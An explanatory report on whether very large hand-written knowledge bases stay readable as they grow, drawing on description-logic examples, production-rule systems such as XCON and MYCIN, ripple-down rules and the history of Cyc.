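# Do very large explicit knowledge bases stay readable? Evidence from Cyc, medicine, knowledge graphs, government rules and software

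## What does it mean to read a large knowledge base, and why does it matter?

A knowledge base is a collection of explicit statements about some subject, written so that a computer program can draw conclusions from them. Each statement, such as "every dog is a mammal" or "Paris is the capital of France", is called an assertion, and the program that draws the conclusions is called an inference engine. Such systems were central to artificial intelligence research in the 1980s and are still in use. Hospitals use them to classify diagnoses, and web encyclopaedias use them to store facts. People have spent four decades writing assertions by hand for Cyc, a knowledge base of common sense. Some knowledge bases hold millions of assertions, and the largest hold far more.

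Part of the appeal of explicit knowledge bases has always been that a person can open one and read it. The line about dogs is easy to understand. But ten million lines that anyone could read one at a time may still form a system that nobody understands. Whether they do is largely a factual question, and there is now considerable experience to draw on. Answering it first requires deciding what it means to read a knowledge base, and even a very small one shows why that is difficult.

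### Six assertions

Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks (2012), in *A Description Logic Primer*, teach the subject with facts about an imaginary family. A knowledge base in their style needs only a few lines:

1. Charles is a brother of Julia.
2. Julia is a parent of John.
3. A brother of someone's parent is that person's uncle.
4. Julia is a mother.
5. Every mother is female.
6. Anyone who is somebody's son is male.

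If someone asks whether Charles is John's uncle, the engine returns yes, although nobody entered that fact. It can work this out in two ways. Working forwards, it matches lines 1 and 2 against the rule in line 3, adds the conclusion to its stored facts, and repeats until it finds nothing new. Working backwards, it starts from the question, finds the one rule about uncles, and looks for a person who links Charles to John as the rule requires, in this case Julia. The conclusion is an entailment, a statement that must be true if the assertions are true, whether or not anybody wrote it down. Logicians define this precisely using interpretations. An interpretation assigns an individual to each name, a set of individuals to each concept (such as "mother"), and a set of pairs of individuals to each relation. A knowledge base O entails a statement α, written O ⊨ α, when α holds in every interpretation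 in which all the assertions of O hold.

Lines 1 and 2 have the form subject, relation, object. A fact in that form is a triple, and a knowledge base made mostly of triples is a knowledge graph. Lines 3, 5 and 6 are general statements about how concepts and relations are connected. A formal list of concepts, with definitions and the relations between them, is an ontology. Many ontologies use a description logic, a deliberately restricted logic for defining concepts, in which a program can compute which concepts fall under which. In this notation, line 5 becomes Mother ⊑ Female. The restriction makes the engine faster. Once the language has "and", "or", "not", "some" and "all", the engine's worst-case running time grows exponentially, according to Krötzsch and colleagues. A more restricted description logic with only "and" and "some" stays within polynomial time, and large ontologies in the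 life sciences tend to use it. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) concede that the engine "runs much too slowly" with a language rich enough for anything one can say in English, though they hold that Cyc has found ways around this.

Human readers bring knowledge to the six lines that the engine lacks. Nothing in the lines implies that brothers are male, so the engine cannot conclude that Charles is male. It also cannot rule out that Charles and John are the same person, because description logics do not assume that different names refer to different individuals. If someone replaced "uncle" and "mother" throughout with random strings, the engine would draw the same conclusions. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth uses this point to argue more generally against the supposed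 readability of explicit models.

Suppose a clerk who means to record that Julia is Ruth's daughter picks the wrong relation and enters "Julia is a son of Ruth". The engine takes line 6 as a premise and concludes that Julia is male, whereas a database with a rule that sons must be male would reject the entry. A reader who expects the engine to reject it too is mistaking an assertion for a constraint, which according to the primer is a very common source of modelling errors. The result is worse if a second clerk adds the sensible line "nobody is both male and female". Julia is then female by lines 4 and 5 and male by line 6 and the mistaken entry, so no interpretation satisfies all the assertions. By the definition above, the knowledge base now entails every statement, including that Charles is Julia's mother.

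The second clerk did nothing wrong and in fact helped, because a program can detect a contradiction, whereas the original mistake would have gone unnoticed. Still, no single line shows the collapse or its cause.

### Local and global readability

A knowledge base is locally readable when a person can read one assertion or rule and understand it. It is globally readable when people can predict what the whole system will conclude, debug it by finding and fixing the causes of wrong conclusions, and audit all of it for errors that nobody has noticed yet.

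Even local readability isn't automatic. The description-logic expression for "those all of whose children are female" also covers people with no children, and forgetting this is a common error, though training corrects it. Global readability is harder because some properties belong only to the whole. Rules that chain relations together, like line 3, can feed into one another in circles, and the engine is guaranteed to finish only if those circles stay within limits that logicians call regularity. Krötzsch and colleagues point out that nobody can check regularity one assertion at a time, and that merging two regular ontologies may produce one that isn't regular.

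Ordinary description logics are monotonic, which means that new assertions can add entailments but never remove any. This helps readers of large systems, because lines 1 to 3 are enough to establish that Charles is John's uncle even if there are ten million other lines, and a person who has those three need not read the rest. Predicting that the system will *not* conclude something is harder, because any of the other lines might supply the missing step. Much everyday knowledge is also not monotonic. Lenat and Marcus want a trustworthy system to treat most of what it holds as true by default and open to revision. With default rules, even predicting that the system will conclude something depends on there being no exception elsewhere.

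The three tests can come apart, and a textbook example of debugging shows how. *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, a section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a knowledge base about the wiring of a house in which someone has named the wrong switch in a rule. The system concludes that a certain light is on when it is off. The user asks how it reached that answer and gets the rule it used: the light is on if it is a light, is working and has power. Only the last condition is false, so the user asks how the system derived that one, and so on down the circuit. At the fourth rule both conditions are true and the conclusion is false, so that rule must be the culprit. The user needs to know the house and nothing about the engine. (When a conclusion is missing, there is no chain of reasoning to walk back along, and the textbook gives a different procedure, in which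 the user looks for a rule that ought to have applied and follows the condition that the engine failed to prove.)

This is a very good result for the debug test. But the procedure begins only when somebody notices that the light is off. As long as the right switch and the wrong one happen to be in the same position, the faulty rule gives correct answers, so a householder who could find the fault in four questions might not notice it for years. Ease of debugging is therefore not evidence that an audit would succeed.

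People can also pass the prediction test and still be bad at noticing errors, according to experiments on a much simpler kind of system. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and its formula was either shown or hidden, but its predictions were the same for everyone. Participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. The last two apartments in the first experiment's test set had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Participants who had seen the formula corrected these mistakes *less* than those who had not. The researchers suspected information overload, and the difference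 almost disappeared when they added a note drawing attention to the unusual apartments. The timing also seems to matter, because in another experiment, where participants made their own estimate first, those who saw the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes.

These experiments are limited evidence about large knowledge bases, because the participants were laypeople and spotting an overpriced apartment is at most a small-scale version of auditing a medical ontology. They do show that showing people how a system works can improve one ability and damage another, even when the system is a formula with at most eight terms.

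### Lipton's distinction

The difference between local and global readability resembles a distinction in machine learning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished three meanings of transparency in a model. Simulatability means that a person can take in the entire model at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each part of the model has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model learns, so it does not apply to a knowledge base written by hand. Lipton concluded that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, since an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

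Decomposability is roughly local readability. Simulatability is stricter than the prediction test, because people can often predict what a system will conclude without retracing each of its steps, as they do with calculators. Nobody can grasp millions of assertions at once, so no knowledge base of that size is simulatable in that sense, and if readability required it, the answer to this report's question would be no. But Lipton notes that the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction are different quantities. A balanced decision tree with a million endpoints takes about twenty yes-or-no questions to use. If most conclusions of a large knowledge base likewise rest on a handful of assertions, its size may matter less than one would fear.

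His caution about decomposability also applies to knowledge bases. In a statistical model, the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, so the meaning of one part depends on which others are present. Similarly, the other assertions in a knowledge base determine how the engine interprets "uncle".

Lipton asks anyone who makes a claim about interpretability to define it first, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues add that the definition should be based on how users behave rather than on the model builder's intuition. A definition based on prediction, debugging and auditing meets both demands, because people either succeed or fail at these tasks.

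### Why the question arises now

Large neural networks store what they learn in billions of numbers that nobody can read as statements, and some researchers hope a different design would allow inspection. Lenat and Marcus argue that explicit knowledge makes the full reasoning behind any answer available and lets people document and audit the source of every step. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), propose a "Scientist AI" that combines a world model, which produces theories as logical statements, with an inference machine, which estimates probabilities from them. They expect the theories to be much easier to interpret than one large network, but concede that the inference machine would itself be a neural network and that many of its quick answers would remain uninterpretable, like a physicist's intuition about how water flows. Dalrymple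 and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), rank possible world models by how much safety they would provide, and one of the higher levels requires a full audit by human experts.

People still dispute whether a machine-learned world model would be readable. Either way, the proposal for a full audit assumes that experts can audit a very large collection of explicit statements, and people have tried this on existing collections.

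### What the existing systems can show

People built most of these systems by hand, so they are at best suggestive evidence about learned ones. Human authors choose names that other people understand and tend to divide a subject along familiar lines, which a learning program need not do. In that respect hand-built systems should be easier to read, and if they turned out to be unreadable, the outlook for learned ones would be poor. But hand-building also involves many authors with inconsistent habits over many years, and a single learning program that favours compact theories, as Bengio's would, might avoid some of that inconsistency.

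The systems also serve different purposes. A medical terminology has to put each disease under the right headings, whereas a benefits system has to make lawful decisions about particular people, and the same error rate could be tolerable in one and unacceptable in the other. The source code of large software is explicit and readable in pieces, but it consists of instructions rather than assertions, so it bears on the question only by analogy.

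The most serious limit of the evidence is that few people have tested readability directly, and the tests that exist are small. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) presents tools that display the reasoning behind an ontology's entailments, and reports interviews about them with ten people who often worked with description logics. Six of the ten found one style of proof easier to understand than the alternative, and three saw no difference. When asked about the individual steps, seven preferred a different style. These are specialists' opinions about single proofs, and they don't show how well anyone could predict or audit a whole ontology. The evidence on that comes mostly from records of other work, such as error counts, repair times, official inquiries and builders' recollections. These records are biased, because errors enter them only where somebody looked for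 them or was harmed.

We would have good evidence for global readability if people who had not written a knowledge base could correctly predict its conclusions on new cases, and could still do so as it grew. It would also help if the time needed to trace a wrong conclusion rose slowly with size, or if reviewers found most of the errors an experimenter had planted. It would count against global readability if errors survived years of expert reading until a program or someone they harmed exposed them, or if builders could not foresee the effects of their own changes.

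Software tools complicate the scoring. If a program finds the contradiction and a person reads only its report, the system has passed a test of some kind, and that should count, since nobody reads ten million lines unaided. But the test shows only that people can find the errors that program can recognise. It could recognise the clerk's error about Julia only after someone had thought to add the rule that nobody is both male and female.

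## How does a set of readable rules become hard to follow as it grows?

Because the family example was monotonic, the order in which the engine used its lines did not affect the conclusions. Order can matter in the many working systems, including several well-known ones of the 1980s, that use production rules. A production rule has a condition and an action, which can add, change or delete a fact. When the conditions of several rules fit the current facts, the engine chooses one rule by a fixed policy and carries out its action, which programmers call firing the rule. It then checks the conditions again, because the facts may have changed.

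Production rules interact even though they rarely refer to one another. One rule may change a fact that another tests, or be an exception to another, and the engine's policy determines which rule runs first. All of this can happen in a very small set of rules.

### Five sensible rules

Imagine a mail-order pharmacy whose packing system has these rules:

1. If an order contains medicine that must stay cold, mark the order urgent.
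2. If an urgent order has no route yet, send it by air.
3. If an order is going by air, use a plain box, since it will arrive the same day.
4. If an order is going by air and contains a lithium battery, send it by road instead.
5. If cold medicine is going by road and has no box yet, use an insulated box.

A customer orders insulin and a battery-powered insulin pump. The engine marks the order urgent and sends it by air. Now the plain-box rule and the battery rule both apply. If the engine fires the plain-box rule first because it comes first in the list, the order goes into a plain box, and then the battery rule switches it to road transport. The insulated-box rule cannot fire because the order already has a box, so the insulin spends several days in ordinary cardboard. If the engine had fired the battery rule first, the plain-box rule would no longer have applied and the insulin would have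 travelled in an insulated box.

Another common policy is to prefer the rule with more conditions, on the theory that it is more specific. Under this policy the pharmacy gets the right answer, since the battery rule has two conditions and the plain-box rule has one. Then a packer points out that heavy orders and gifts need other boxes, and a programmer narrows the plain-box rule to orders that are going by air, weigh under five kilos and are not gifts. That rule now has three conditions, so it fires before the battery rule, and the insulin is again packed in a plain cardboard box. The edit was correct, had nothing to do with medicine or batteries, and only made a rule apply less often.

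Once a customer complains about warm insulin, a reviewer could find the cause in minutes from a record of the four rule firings. To catch the problem earlier, the reviewer has to think of an order that combines cold medicine with a battery. Comparing the plain-box rule with the battery rule would show only that some orders travel by road in a plain box. That is fine for a torch and wrong only for cold medicine, which neither rule mentions. Rules for welfare benefits can combine to produce wrong results in the same way, with worse consequences.

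### Counting the interactions

If a system's rules test 20 yes-or-no conditions, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible cases. A set of 1,000 rules contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs that might interact, and about 166 million groups of three. Anyone adding a rule also has more possible interactions to consider as the set grows, from ten pairings in a set of ten rules to a thousand in a set of a thousand.

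These numbers overstate the difficulty, because many combinations of conditions are impossible or never occur. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, a paper on expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), argues that in real applications most possible patterns of data may never occur, so a program that checks whether the rules cover every case is not much use. It also warns that systems which look fairly complete still make stupid errors.

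Most pairs of rules also have no facts in common. Suppose an author divides 1,000 rules into 50 modules of 20, and rules interact only with others in their own module. Each module then has 190 pairs, which makes 9,500 in all, less than 2 per cent of the 499,500 possible pairs. The modules also have to exchange results, but even if every module did so with every other, that would add only 1,225 connections to check.

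The saving depends on the modules really being separate. In a typical production-rule language, any rule can read or change any fact, so sorting the rules into 50 files changes nothing unless something also limits which facts each file's rules can touch. In the pharmacy, a "routes" module and a "boxes" module would look tidy and would still spoil the insulin, since the box depends on a route that later changes. (Cyc's builders divide its assertions into contexts partly for the sake of this kind of separation.)

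### Experiments with small rule sets

The controlled experiments on how people read rules use sets far smaller than any working system, but they do indicate which kinds of growth make rules hardest to follow. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used an imaginary machine that recommends meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw a short set of rules and some facts about one alien. The questions were what the machine would recommend, whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and whether the verdict would change if one of the facts changed. The researchers recruited 900 people online for six experiments and kept 367, mainly by dropping those who failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already do the task.

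The rule sets had two, five or ten lines. Each extra line added about one second to the time people needed for a correct answer, though this effect was statistically significant for only one of the two kinds of recommendation. Each newly defined concept, meaning a named combination of facts that later lines refer to, added about six seconds. Because a concept is a very simple case of one rule feeding another, this suggests that chains of rules burden a reader more than length does. The comparison is somewhat biased against concepts, though, because the researchers designed the questions so that people had to work through every concept but could skim the lines for the one that applied.

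The result also complicates the case for modular design, since programmers normally advise naming a repeated combination. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the concepts had names than when the researchers wrote each one out in full wherever it occurred. Lage and colleagues suspect that the names made the rules harder to scan, but they mention an earlier experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which meaningful intermediate concepts sometimes helped. Names may save readers more effort when they are already familiar than when they are arbitrary.

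None of these changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this made the difficulty show up in response times instead. People took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a changed fact would change the verdict than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. In the experiments on size, the odds of a correct answer to a question about a change were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds for a prediction. People who maintain rules face an even harder version of that question, because they change the rules themselves and have to think about every case.

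Apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest that larger models are harder to follow. A two-term formula helped participants predict the model's output, but those who saw a formula with only eight terms did worse at this than those who saw no formula. They were also the worst at estimating the prices themselves. The researchers found this pattern in the first two experiments, with 1,250 and 750 participants, but had not preregistered it as a prediction, so it deserves some caution.

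In the same experiments, the researchers found a flaw by reading the formula and asking where it would fail. It added $350,000 for every bathroom whatever the number of bedrooms, so it would badly overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants, busy with one apartment after another, tended to miss this. Explicit rules may therefore help a person who is looking for errors much more than one who is using the system for everyday work.

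Rules also seem to be harder to read when their order matters. In an "else-if" list, each rule applies only if all the rules above it have failed, so to apply the tenth rule a reader must know that the first nine failed. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a survey, sent to 70 undergraduates, that asked them to make predictions using five kinds of rule-based model. Accuracy was lowest with the ordered list. The researchers attributed this to the "else-if" structure, but the models also differed in size and form, and one of the two that did best was the researchers' own. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an earlier experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people read independent if-then rules faster and more accurately than ordered lists.

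### XCON

XCON is the best-known case of trouble with a large rule set. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, let customers order its machines in a great many variants, so staff had to check that each order was complete and that the parts would fit together. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes XCON, which he wrote for this job and first called R1. The program took a customer's order, added or replaced parts where necessary, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components of a typical system fitted together. Digital's manufacturing staff used it regularly from January 1980.

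XCON was a commercial success. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, saving an estimated $25 million a year, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a Middlesex University teaching page. But *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 the program had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 changed rules a year, or 60 a week. Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory but found the program increasingly difficult to change. The company designed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the system in it.

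Half the rules changed every year because the products changed, and any description of those products, however readable, would have needed the same updates. The rate of change alone is therefore weak evidence against rules. The stronger evidence is that each change was getting harder. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, attribute this to large rule sets usually leaving the purpose of each rule unstated. A maintainer could read what a rule did but, without knowing its purpose, could not tell whether it was still needed. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, add that the product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. Digital responded by dividing the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialise.

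### Rules with a stated purpose

Yen and colleagues propose that a rule's action should name an operation, and that separate pieces of code, called methods, should describe how to perform it. Their example rule contains only the instruction to display a car's status whenever somebody opens the driver's door. Separate methods check the tyre pressure or brake fluid, and a programmer can add another without changing the rule. The programmer also chooses how the engine selects among the methods for each operation, instead of relying on a policy hidden inside the engine.

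They also replace counting conditions with a logical test: one method is more specific than another only if it applies in a subset of the situations where the other applies. This test would have handled the packer's edit in the pharmacy better. After the edit, some battery orders weigh more than five kilos and some light orders contain no battery, so neither rule is more specific, and the programmer has reason to state which should take priority. If nobody does, Yen and colleagues' system by default picks the most recently defined method. Order then matters again, but at least a reader can find where it does.

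PROSE, a program Wright and colleagues built to configure telephone equipment at AT&T, offers a rough comparison with XCON. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's, but the PROSE team wrote the product knowledge in a language from the same family as description logics. Most of it states what a valid configuration looks like rather than giving instructions to carry out in order. For example, two types of circuit pack share seven slots on one shelf, so the number of packs of one type can be at most seven minus the number of the other. A compiler or later tests caught many contradictions. Product experts joined the developers' code reviews, and with a little help they could follow the code and correct misunderstandings.

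This evidence comes from people who built the system, and the checks caught only contradictions. If the developers had entered eight slots for a shelf with seven, and nothing else in the knowledge base conflicted with that, only an expert could have noticed. Still, the expert reviews are one of the few reported cases in which people other than the developers read a working knowledge base and found faults in it. The language probably helped because it was limited. It could not express "or" or "not", which Wright and colleagues did not find a serious handicap for their products.

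### Missing reasons

Modules limit how many rules a reader has to consider together, but they do not help if the rules leave out what the reader needs to know. The clearest evidence of this comes from MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. William Clancey recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he joined the project in January 1975 and by April had written an essay asking why one simple rule, about the antibiotic tetracycline and young children, was so hard to understand.

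Doctors avoid giving tetracycline to young children because it can permanently stain developing teeth. The program could apply its rule without any information about teeth. But a reader who doesn't know the reason cannot judge when to break the rule, for example when a child has a dangerous infection and no other drug will work. A maintainer who doesn't know it cannot tell whether a new drug from the same family needs a similar rule.

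Clancey studied MYCIN's rules when he tried to use them to teach medical students. He concludes in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that individual rules play different roles and have different kinds of justification, and that much of the design knowledge is not stated in the rules. Some of it appears only in the order of a rule's clauses. For example, a rule might check that a patient is an adult before it asks about heavy drinking. The order stops the program from asking a doctor whether a young child drinks, but a student who reads the rule sees only two conditions joined by "and". Clancey argues that making this structure and strategy explicit would help people understand and modify the system.

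If understanding a rule includes knowing why it is there, this makes individual rules less readable, as well as the whole set. By 1993 Clancey had come to see written reasons as accounts that people construct afterwards, which help later readers interpret and improve a rule, rather than as objective proof that the rule was correct. They can therefore be incomplete or wrong, and someone has to maintain them too.

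### Corrections attached to cases

GARVAN-ES1, an Australian medical system that interpreted thyroid tests, went into routine use in 1984 and produced some 6,000 interpretations a year. As its developers added rules for cases it got wrong, it grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses and became difficult to maintain. This happened even though it was a tenth of XCON's size and thyroid medicine changes much more slowly than the computer catalogue XCON covered.

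Compton and Jansen trace the problem to how experts supply rules. They argue that an expert explaining a conclusion justifies it rather than reporting how he reached it, and that the justification varies with the context. An expert explaining why a patient has one condition and not another will mention what distinguishes them and leave out the dozens of things they have in common. The explanation is accurate in that setting, but it becomes unreliable when an engineer turns it into a general rule and the system applies it to patients the expert was not thinking about.

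Their remedy, ripple-down rules, keeps each correction in the context that prompted it. Suppose the pharmacy starts again with one default rule, that every order goes by road in a plain box. An order of insulin goes out this way and a pharmacist objects. She gives the right conclusion and picks a feature that distinguishes this order from the one before it, and the program attaches an exception to the rule that went wrong. Later an order with a pump goes by air, and she corrects that too. The result looks like this:

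- Every order: by road, in a plain box.
  - Except if it contains cold medicine: by air, in a plain box.
    - Except if it also contains a lithium battery: by road, in an insulated box.

The engine considers an exception only for orders that satisfied the rule above it, so the battery correction cannot affect torches. The program also keeps the order that prompted each rule, and a new exception must not apply to the stored order that the rule above it handled correctly. Nobody has to choose a firing policy or look for interactions across the whole set. A teaching example from UNSW in Sydney shows that such a structure can be rewritten as ordinary if-then rules, each including the conditions that lead to it.

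When researchers rebuilt the thyroid system in this form, it had about 550 simpler rules, and they could develop about ten rules an hour instead of two a day. Some of that gain may have come from having the earlier system to work from. In *Ripple Down Rules*, Compton sets the goal that changes should not get harder to make as the system develops, and he considers it achieved for classification problems, where there are commercial products. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) examines logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells such products, and finds experts still adding knowledge after years of use. That fits Compton's claim that change stays manageable, but it also suggests that the experts kept meeting cases the rules did not handle.

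The tradeoff is that these rules are harder to read than ordinary ones. The line about the lithium battery makes no sense without the lines above it. To learn when a line applies in a large structure, a reader may have to go up through many levels and check which earlier exceptions failed. General knowledge also ends up scattered. If the pharmacy later sells pet vaccines and someone handles them in another branch of the rules, the battery exception does not cover them and somebody has to enter it again, so an auditor who wants to know how the system treats batteries has no single rule to read.

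Ripple-down rules therefore work very well for debugging but help little with auditing. The pharmacist would add the insulated box only after an order of insulin and a pump had come up and she had noticed how the system was going to send it.

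## What did forty years of hand-written assertions in Cyc show?

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat and a few colleagues began Cyc, named after "encyclopedia", by writing down everyday knowledge in advance, with no particular problem in mind. This was almost the opposite of ripple-down rules, which grow only when somebody notices a mistake. Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in 2023, from 1995 at Cycorp, a company he set up for the purpose.

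### The plan and the result

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that expert systems failed on problems their builders had not foreseen because the systems had no general knowledge to fall back on. A doctor who is stuck can use common sense, or can think of an infection as an invading army and ask what a general would do. Lenat and colleagues also thought that a large knowledge base would be easier to extend than a small one, because an author could copy a similar entry and change the details, and would find closer matches as the number of entries grew. Digital's experience with XCON over the next two years suggested the opposite.

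Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025) is a hostile but detailed history of the project, drawn from papers, talks, press reports and archived web pages. According to Liu, the 1985 plan was to encode 400 encyclopaedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993. Most articles had a single paragraph, which took one person about a day to encode, so the team expected to need 150 person-years. The team soon decided to record instead the knowledge that encyclopaedias leave out because every reader already has it. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) gives some examples: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

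The published figures come from different people and are not all equally reliable.

| Date | Assertions | Labour or cost to date | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1990 | 1 million | | Cyc's builders, as Liu reports |
| 1995 | About 1 million, entered by hand | About 100 person-years | Lenat |
| 2001–2002 | 1.5 million | $60 million | Press reports that Liu collected |
| 2015 | 15 million | | Lenat in a talk, as Liu reports |
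| 2021 | Over 25 million | | Cycorp, as Liu reports |
| 2022 | About 30 million | 2,000 person-years, $200 million | Liu's own tally |

The team changed to a new language around 1990 and had to re-enter much of its knowledge, so the count did not rise between the first two rows.

By 1995, the project had used two thirds of its planned labour and had produced a million assertions. The 1985 estimate was reasonable about how fast people could write assertions, but far too low about how many they would have to write before Cyc could do without them. Lenat expected that once the knowledge base was big enough, Cyc would learn the rest by reading and eventually by running its own experiments. Lenat and Guha (1990) argued in *CYC* that the project might finish within five years. In 1995, Lenat had high hopes for the next ten years. By 2016, Cyc had at least fifteen times as many assertions as in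 1995 and Lenat was describing it as essentially done, but it was still not learning on its own.

Liu concludes that Cyc failed, and it did fall short of Lenat's goal of general intelligence, but that doesn't show that Cyc is hard to read. According to Liu, by the end Lenat named translating ordinary English into Cyc's language as the obstacle, and a program can be bad at that even if people have written its assertions clearly.

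Liu notes that Lenat and Marcus describe a process in which staff check every new assertion by hand to see whether it is true by default, whether it is general enough and where it belongs. Cycorp tried to speed this up with a program that turned English sentences into assertions and used Cyc's existing knowledge to weed out bad ones. In 2006 human reviewers judged only about half of the resulting assertions correct. Without the reviewers, Cyc would have gained roughly one error for every correct assertion, even though the program could draw on more than a million existing assertions to filter new ones. The hand-checking that slowed Cyc's growth probably also kept its contents in decent condition.

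Liu's figures suggest that adding to Cyc did not get harder as it grew. The cost of an assertion stayed at about $5 from 1990 to 2010 and fell to about $0.70 after 2015. It should have risen if authors had found it increasingly hard to fit new assertions among the old ones, as XCON's maintainers did with rules. Liu warns that many of the later assertions may have been business rules that a client had already written down, which are easier to encode than common sense. The figures also measure the cost of adding an assertion, so they provide little evidence of how hard it would be to find a wrong one later.

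### Reading one assertion

Cyc's language is called CycL. The line about dogs from the beginning of this report looks like this:

(#$genls #$Dog #$Mammal)

The first word names a relation that holds when everything in one category also belongs to another. Since about 2000, a program has been able to translate such lines into stiff but correct English ("Dogs are mammals"), so people who don't know the notation can read much of Cyc line by line.

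Cyc's notation is in some ways clearer than English. In 1985 the team wanted to record that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings. Lenat and colleagues found six things this could mean, including that the wings are short in centimetres, shorter than those of other water birds, or small compared with the rest of the grebe's body. The team meant that the ratio of wing to body is lower in grebes than in water birds generally. They created a separate relation for each of the six meanings, with names such as "relativeMagnitude" and "relPartMagnitude", so an assertion that uses one of them has a definite meaning. But a reader who has not learned the differences between the six will probably take any of them to mean "small wings" and accept a line that uses the wrong one.

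Early versions of Cyc stored knowledge as a list of properties for each concept. This was awkward for facts that relate three things, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", and for statements about what someone believes or wants. Lenat therefore moved to a much richer logic, in which an assertion can also be about another assertion. Authors can record who entered a group of rules and when, or state that one assertion has more exceptions than another.

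Most of what Cyc holds is true only by default. For example, people can usually see one another's noses but not their hearts, but this may be false in an operating theatre. At first Cyc's team handled such cases as the builders of many expert systems did, by giving each rule a number for how certain it was. Lenat reports that authors then began adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places so that one rule would narrowly beat another. With dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, this became unmanageable. The team replaced most of the numbers with comparisons such as "assertion A is less likely than assertion B", which are much more readable. To answer a question, the engine collects arguments for and against and compares them. A reviewer can disagree with an explicit comparison, but can hardly disagree with a difference between 0.99982 and 0.99981. However,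 each comparison is a separate line, so the reviewer has to know that it exists.

Lenat also preferred a few general assertions to many particular ones. Cyc knew of about a thousand occupations in 1995. The team could have entered about a million lines such as "surgeons are rarely masons". Instead they entered about a thousand lines such as "surgeons are doctors", plus a general rule that any two professions are likely to have little to do with each other unless one is a special case of the other. This was clearly the better choice, since it left about a thousandth as much to read. But the meaning of the knowledge base now depends partly on which lines are absent. If an author forgets to enter "paediatricians are doctors", the general rule applies to that pair, and Cyc will treat a given paediatrician as unlikely to be a doctor. A reviewer who checks the lines one by one will find nothing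 wrong, because each is still true or sensible.

Early in the project, Cyc inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. According to a 2001 press account quoted by Liu, someone had correctly entered that bronze remains bronze whether it is solid or liquid, but nobody had thought it necessary to enter that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape. Liu also cites a 2003 press report that Cyc once proposed a school of a thousand dolphins carrying explosives as a way to attack the Hoover Dam.

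Such surprises troubled Cyc's builders less than they would trouble an auditor. In a 1991 paper, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, wrote that an AI program must be able to behave in ways its experimenter doesn't expect, because that is how researchers find out that their ideas are wrong. This makes sense as a research method, but it also means that two of the field's leading advocates of explicit knowledge did not expect a system to pass the prediction test, at least while it was under construction.

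### Contexts

At first the team put all its assertions into a common pool, where each had to be true everywhere. Few everyday statements are true everywhere, and even "You can see people's noses" is false in total darkness. The team therefore began sorting assertions into contexts called microtheories, each a group of assertions that share assumptions. One might assume that everyone concerned is awake, healthy and able to see, and that the light is good. Another might describe weddings, camping or a vampire novel. When the engine uses an assertion from one microtheory in another, it must also bring along any assumptions the second does not share. Lenat compares the arrangement to a suit of armour made of small, rigid plates that meet at a few joints.

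Microtheories solve the problem in the clerks' family example, where every statement followed from one contradiction. Two microtheories can disagree, for instance about whether God has a son, and nothing follows from the disagreement because the engine never treats both as true at once. Lenat and Feigenbaum said that a very large knowledge base does not need to be consistent as a whole and probably cannot be.

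Cyc's developers were probably right to tolerate disagreement between contexts, but this meant that contradictions between them could no longer reveal errors. In the family example, a program could detect the mistake about Julia because it led to a contradiction. If the mistaken line had been in a microtheory about Ruth's relatives and the line about mothers in another that the engine never combined with it, no program would have reported anything.

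The number of microtheories also grew. Lenat mentions hundreds of long-lived ones in 1995, and by 2010 there were more than 20,000. Some were 50 levels deep in a hierarchy where lower microtheories inherit from higher ones. To tell whether an assertion applies to a question, a reader has to know which microtheory the question belongs to and what that microtheory inherits.

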